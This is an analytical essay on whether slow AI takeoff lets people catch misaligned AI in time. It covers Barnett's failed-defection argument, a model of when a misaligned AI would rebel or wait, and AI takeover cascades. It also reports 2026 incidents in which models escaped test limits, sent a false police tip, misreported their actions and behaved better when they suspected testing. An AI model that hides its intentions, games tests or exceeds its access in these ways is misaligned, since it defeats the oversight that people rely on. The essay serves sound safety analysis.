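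In 2023 a defender of slow takeoff proposed using the revenue of weaker AI to score the debate. Suppose that under fast takeoff, this revenue could stop anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before explosive growth begins, and is equally likely to stop in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Under slow takeoff, it would be expected to pass through all six. The defender guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion that year, two steps up. It had only a two-thirds chance of getting that far under fast takeoff, so the odds should shift by a factor of 1.5 towards slow takeoff. At $100 billion the factor would be three.

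A sceptic replied that believing in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much weaker AI will earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so nobody should have been surprised that AI could earn $1 billion. The defender answered that if weaker AI transforms the world first, takeoff has been slow by definition, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect some limit on what weaker AI will earn.

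The defender is right about that, and large revenues are evidence against the view that weaker AI would be nearly useless. They are much weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that would earn nothing until very late. We can also learn almost nothing from them about a model that its developer has never sold.

What customers learn from public models applies to private ones only as far as the two are alike, which depends on how long developers wait before release. By METR's recent measure, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, a company that holds a model back for three months has AI that can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the public's can, and after a year's delay, about seven times as long. Someone who used the public models every day could not tell from them which delay applied.

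## From gradual progress to failures seen in time

When many people use weaker AI, more of them can see it fail. The last of the three further claims is that people will notice and understand these failures while there is still time to act. Christiano was more cautious in 2018. He wrote that in a slow takeoff it would become quite obvious, well before any final catastrophe, that AI was going to transform the world. People would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand and respond to AI. But all of this would happen within a few years, in a world changing very quickly, so "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance."

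Most of that passage is about people learning that AI matters, rather than learning that a particular AI system is misaligned. A government that watches AI take over half of all office work knows that AI matters, but it may not know whether that AI would turn on its owners if it could. General alarm can produce laws and research money, but engineers can't fix a system without knowing what is wrong with it. Even the general alarm could come late if, as Kokotajlo fears, people lose control before growth accelerates.

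### Five premises

The optimistic argument that others drew from gradual progress goes further than Christiano's passage. It says that people will correct the faults of AI as they go along, and it needs all of the following to be true:

1. A weaker AI has the same fault that would make a stronger one dangerous.
2. The weaker AI acts on the fault, so there is something to see.
3. People notice what it did and understand why.
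4. Enough time remains before the stronger AI arrives.
5. The people in charge respond in a way that works.

Gradual progress mainly supports the idea that weaker systems share the fault. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, and developers build them all in much the same way, a fault in one probably existed in its predecessors. But if Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI, it would be built differently, and the failures of today's chatbots may have little to do with it.

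Gradual progress only partly supports the claim that failures will be seen in time. Small steps mean that several generations of AI will separate the first visible failure from the first dangerous system, but they don't determine how long a generation lasts. Small steps may also make failures easier to understand, because engineers can compare a new system with a familiar one, but they don't ensure that anyone will look for failures or respond well to them.

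Suppose, with invented numbers, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. If each has a 95% chance, the result is about 77%. People may get more than one try, and three independent tries with a 33% chance each would give a 70% chance of at least one success. But the tries are unlikely to be independent, since a company that misses one failure because of poor monitoring will probably miss the next one too.

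### Failed rebellions before successful ones

Barnett argued in 2019 that weaker systems would reveal the most worrying fault, which is that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once they can no longer stop it. If AI advanced in one jump, developers would have to get its goals right the first time. But if each AI is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those that monitor it, one that turns on people will probably lose, and its developers will shut it down. Barnett expected the result to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than like world domination. He wrote that some defections will fail before the first one succeeds, and that people will learn from the failures. He added that he wasn't proposing this as a standard for safety.

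One reader replied that an AI too weak to win has no reason to try. It could keep doing its job, become one of the older systems that people rely on, and wait for a better opportunity. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, then most of the monitors will eventually be misaligned too. The reader agreed that gradual progress gives more warning, because some systems will presumably defect early.

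Barnett answered that if an AI could hide its intentions indefinitely, he would already count that as a successful defection. This preserves the order of events but makes the expected warning much weaker, because the first failure would be an AI caught concealing something, which is easier to explain away than an attempted revolt.

A small model helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, getting caught is worth 0, and continuing to behave is worth *w*. The AI gains by rebelling only if its chance of success is greater than *w*. If *w* is 0.9, the AI behaves perfectly when its chance is 50%, 70% or 89%, and rebels at 91%. A gradual rise in ability therefore produces a sudden change in behaviour. The first attempt succeeds about nine times in ten, so there is probably no failed rebellion to learn from.

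If *w* is 0.2, the AI tries as soon as its chance passes one in five, and about four in five first attempts fail. An AI might value waiting so little if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a successor that didn't share its goals. It might also overestimate its chances. The failed defections Barnett describes are therefore likely if AIs are impatient or overconfident, but neither trait follows from gradual progress.

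Yudkowsky's AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing is an example of this. It is nearly as capable as one that can hide everything, but it has reason to wait. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he also expected that a weaker AI would come first, which would partly grasp its situation and avoid a few actions that its operators would dislike. He thought most operators would be delighted that it knows what they think is bad. A well-aligned AI would behave the same way, so operators can't tell much from good behaviour alone.

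Yudkowsky acknowledged that the operators might instead recognise the warning, stop, and try to fix the AI, but he expected them to fail and somebody else to go ahead.

### Knowing about a fault without being able to fix it

Several readers of Barnett's post also doubted that knowing about a fault would let people fix it. One imagined a time when people can easily build superhuman AIs that they know are misaligned, but nobody can build an aligned one. Each AI is too weak to take over alone and mostly follows instructions, so every company earns a great deal by using more of them while adding only a little to the total risk. At some point that is hard to predict, the AIs together become strong enough to take over, and a cascade of failures leaves them in control.

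Another reader expected that even a careful project with a lead of several years would fail by default. Its systems would keep failing its tests, and the team wouldn't know how to fix the underlying problem. The team might then lose its lead, ignore some of the tests, or patch each failure until it or the AI found a gap in the tests.

Others were more hopeful. One wrote that if developers had a completely reliable test for misalignment, they could use it throughout training, go back to the moment when the AI went wrong and work out what they had done. He thought this was more likely than not to work, but agreed that it depended heavily on the test having no gaps a clever system could exploit. Another thought that learning what people value is easier than taking over the world, so an AI capable of a takeover would already contain most of what its developers needed.

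Another participant asked for examples of faults that would be easy to fix once a team could reproduce them. He had in mind a discouraging case, in which programmers keep patching an AI's goal and each time the AI finds the nearest route they haven't blocked.

### The pandemic as a test of institutions

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote that the pandemic gave a rough idea of how institutions would respond to a slow takeoff. She thought a slow takeoff would give people a chance to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

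Governments had dealt with SARS, a less successful coronavirus, but didn't apply its lessons to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most didn't stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. Krakovna noted that playing down the danger looked prudent, while calling for early action looked like panic. She expected the same with AI, and concluded that unless institutions improved, slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff.

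Shah replied with three differences between the virus and AI. The pandemic had brought many new problems, whereas he expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful. Institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for the virus, but he expected them to have several years with AI. Finally, researchers hoped to learn from weak systems how to prevent dangerous ones from being built, while governments in 2020 were trying to limit the damage from a virus that already existed.

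Other commenters listed well-understood failures in the response to the virus, and Shah accepted that these counted against his point about new problems. Krakovna added that governments could have foreseen the shortage of masks and can reduce the risk of pandemics beforehand. Shah's best point was about time, but it relies on having years to respond. A two-month delay uses up about 6% of three years but a third of six months. He also conceded that, without a definite crisis, institutions might have no pressure to decide quickly.

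Arguing from institutions alone, Shah claimed only that the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. An online post, *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, also found that slow takeoff wasn't safer in every respect, though it seemed more likely overall to end well.

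One commenter argued that disaster was the natural prediction if people could solve problems only after encountering them. Shah said this depended on what counts as encountering a problem. He gave the example of an AI that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but went round in circles collecting speed boosts. The narrowest lesson its developers could draw is that the scoring on that level is badly designed, which doesn't help with any other system. The broadest is that AI sometimes does things people don't want, and solving that problem would mean solving alignment as a whole. A useful lesson falls between these, general enough to apply to the next AI and specific enough to act on.

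Another commenter pictured several companies with similar technology two years before the critical moment, some as careful as New Zealand or Singapore had been and others less so. Many developers near the frontier could therefore make an adequate response harder. If five developers each have a 90% chance of heeding a warning and decide independently, there is only a 59% chance that all of them will heed it. One careless company matters less if its AI can't do great harm alone.

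Krakovna returned to the comparison after the Omicron variant appeared. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries had banned travel after Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. But governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. The faster response gave her some hope that institutions might also get better at responding to AI after a series of limited disasters, at least if the warnings resembled ones they had seen before. If she is right, many small failures are more useful than one large one, and gradual progress makes the small ones more likely to come first.

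Yudkowsky doubted that reactions would be proportional to warnings. He wrote that if somebody had flown a small plane into a building and killed 100 people a year before 11 September 2001, the world would not have responded with a smaller version of its response to the September 11 attacks.

### Failures on record

By late 2026 there were real failures to examine. Some earlier evidence came from staged situations, in which Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In 2026, AI agents also took unauthorised actions affecting real organisations, mostly while being tested.

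| What happened | Who noticed | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system in January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | August, about seven months later | Anthropic searched far more of its records |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | The institute reported it on 4 August | The institute stopped routinely allowing internet access |
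| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | Anthropic | It told the police on 7 October, 81 days later | Anthropic cut live web access in its internal tests and began changing its training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was dishonest about its actions and went beyond its instructions | OpenAI's researchers | Before the planned October release | OpenAI cancelled the release |

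These cases give some support to the premise that weaker systems share the faults of stronger ones. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting forms it shouldn't have, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of this behaviour was what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. If the same tendency caused some of Mythos 5's actions, people could have studied it in a much weaker model.

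GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against relying on a model's predecessor to predict how it will behave. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A model's conduct can get worse from one version to the next even while its abilities improve gradually.

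The models in these cases did act on their faults, as the optimists' argument requires. But the table can include only failures that somebody found. An AI waiting for a better opportunity would not appear in it, so we can't use these cases to estimate how many such AIs there are.

### How the failures came to light

Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. It announced them on 30 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

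The search missed the January break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found another set of records in which the model had internet access in August, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic had released the finished Opus 4.6 in February, about six months before it learned what the early version had done. At METR's newer doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of task that AI can complete roughly triples in seven months, about as long as the break-in went unnoticed. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would only double.

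Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Barnett had this kind of monitoring in mind, where existing AIs check other AIs, and it works only as long as the reviewing AI is trustworthy.

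Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police's website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it from Anthropic. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026), though the dates put the delay at 81 days. The tip did no apparent harm, but the delay was still longer than the two months that institutions took to act on the virus in early 2020.

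It took longer to understand a failure than to notice it. In the British test, the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, when the safeguards are on.

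The institute wasn't sure when the model realised its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the four earlier break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An AI that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise may mainly need a better test environment, but one that does so knowing the company is real has something wrong with it. The victim suffers the same damage either way. Anthropic published its assessment of the British runs 80 days after the institute's report.

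### When an AI suspects a test

Models can also make the opposite mistake, or correctly guess that a situation is a test and behave better as a result. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether Anthropic was training or testing it, according to a February 2026 report by Upstox, an Indian stockbroker's news site. It generally kept more closely to safety expectations when it suspected someone was watching. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it hid important problems, because the company had improved its tests and could also examine the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

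Even a moderate effect could distort test results. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it identifies as tests. Testers would measure 4% if it never recognised a test, but 1.3% if it recognised nine in ten, even though its behaviour in ordinary tasks is the same. As models gradually get better at recognising tests, the measured rate falls, which can make failures harder to notice and could lead developers to mistake the fall for progress in safety.

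In a risk report, Anthropic also counted Opus 4.6's continuity with earlier models as evidence against deception that would undermine its tests. This argument is reasonable if people know the earlier models well. The undiscovered break-in of January 2026 shows that a developer can have large gaps in its knowledge of its own models, though the break-in wasn't evidence of deception.

### Whether the responses were good enough

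The companies did respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor, built by the end of August, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behaviour it can recognise, this cuts the delay from months to almost nothing. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that in October the company also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

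These measures limit what an AI can access but don't change what it is inclined to do. Anthropic said it was also changing its training, but that will work only if Claude becomes more willing to stop, rather than merely avoiding the workarounds its developers know about. The staged blackmail cases show how hard this is to judge. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, yet its later case studies contain other kinds of misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. Developers may have fixed one symptom without fixing the cause, or researchers may have looked in more places.

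OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is a stronger response than a patch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its model development to be safe internally as well as when a product reaches users. But OpenAI still planned to develop safer models that it expected to be even more capable, so the warning stopped one product without stopping the advance in capability. The warning also came from internal testing rather than from public use, which OpenAI's policy of gradual release was meant to learn from.

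Whether all this happened in time depends on how far away dangerous AI is. Anthropic said the cases in its October report had minimal impact, and people had time to correct what they found. If full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away, as the extrapolation from METR's study suggested, a fault that went unnoticed for seven months would last for most of the time left.

### What both sides predicted

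An optimist can point out that AI failed in minor ways before it failed in catastrophic ones, and that people noticed, changed their systems and cancelled a release. Shah had predicted roughly that in 2019. Yudkowsky had also expected that people would be able to look back on earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one, but he disagreed with Shah about what would happen next.

If the optimists had given a 95% chance to visible but limited failures by 2026 and the pessimists had given 80%, seeing the failures should shift the odds towards the optimists by a factor of only about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but the factor will be small whenever both sides thought the observation likely.

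A decline in reported failures might not mean that fewer occurred. If AI agents commit 25 serious violations in a year and people find 80% of them, the public hears of 20. If it hears of ten the next year, there may have been only 12 or 13 violations, or there may have been 25 again with people finding 40%. Telling these apart requires an independent estimate of the share of failures that go unnoticed. People could get one by planting known violations in the records and counting how many the monitors catch, but this would measure only how well the monitors find the kinds of failure people thought to plant.

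The two sides disagree more sharply about whether repairs last. If developers correct a fault in a weak model and it stays corrected in much stronger ones, even when there is no sign of a test, that would be evidence for Shah's view. If the same fault keeps returning in new forms, that would favour Yudkowsky's. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI repaired in 2026 were too recent for anyone to know which would happen.
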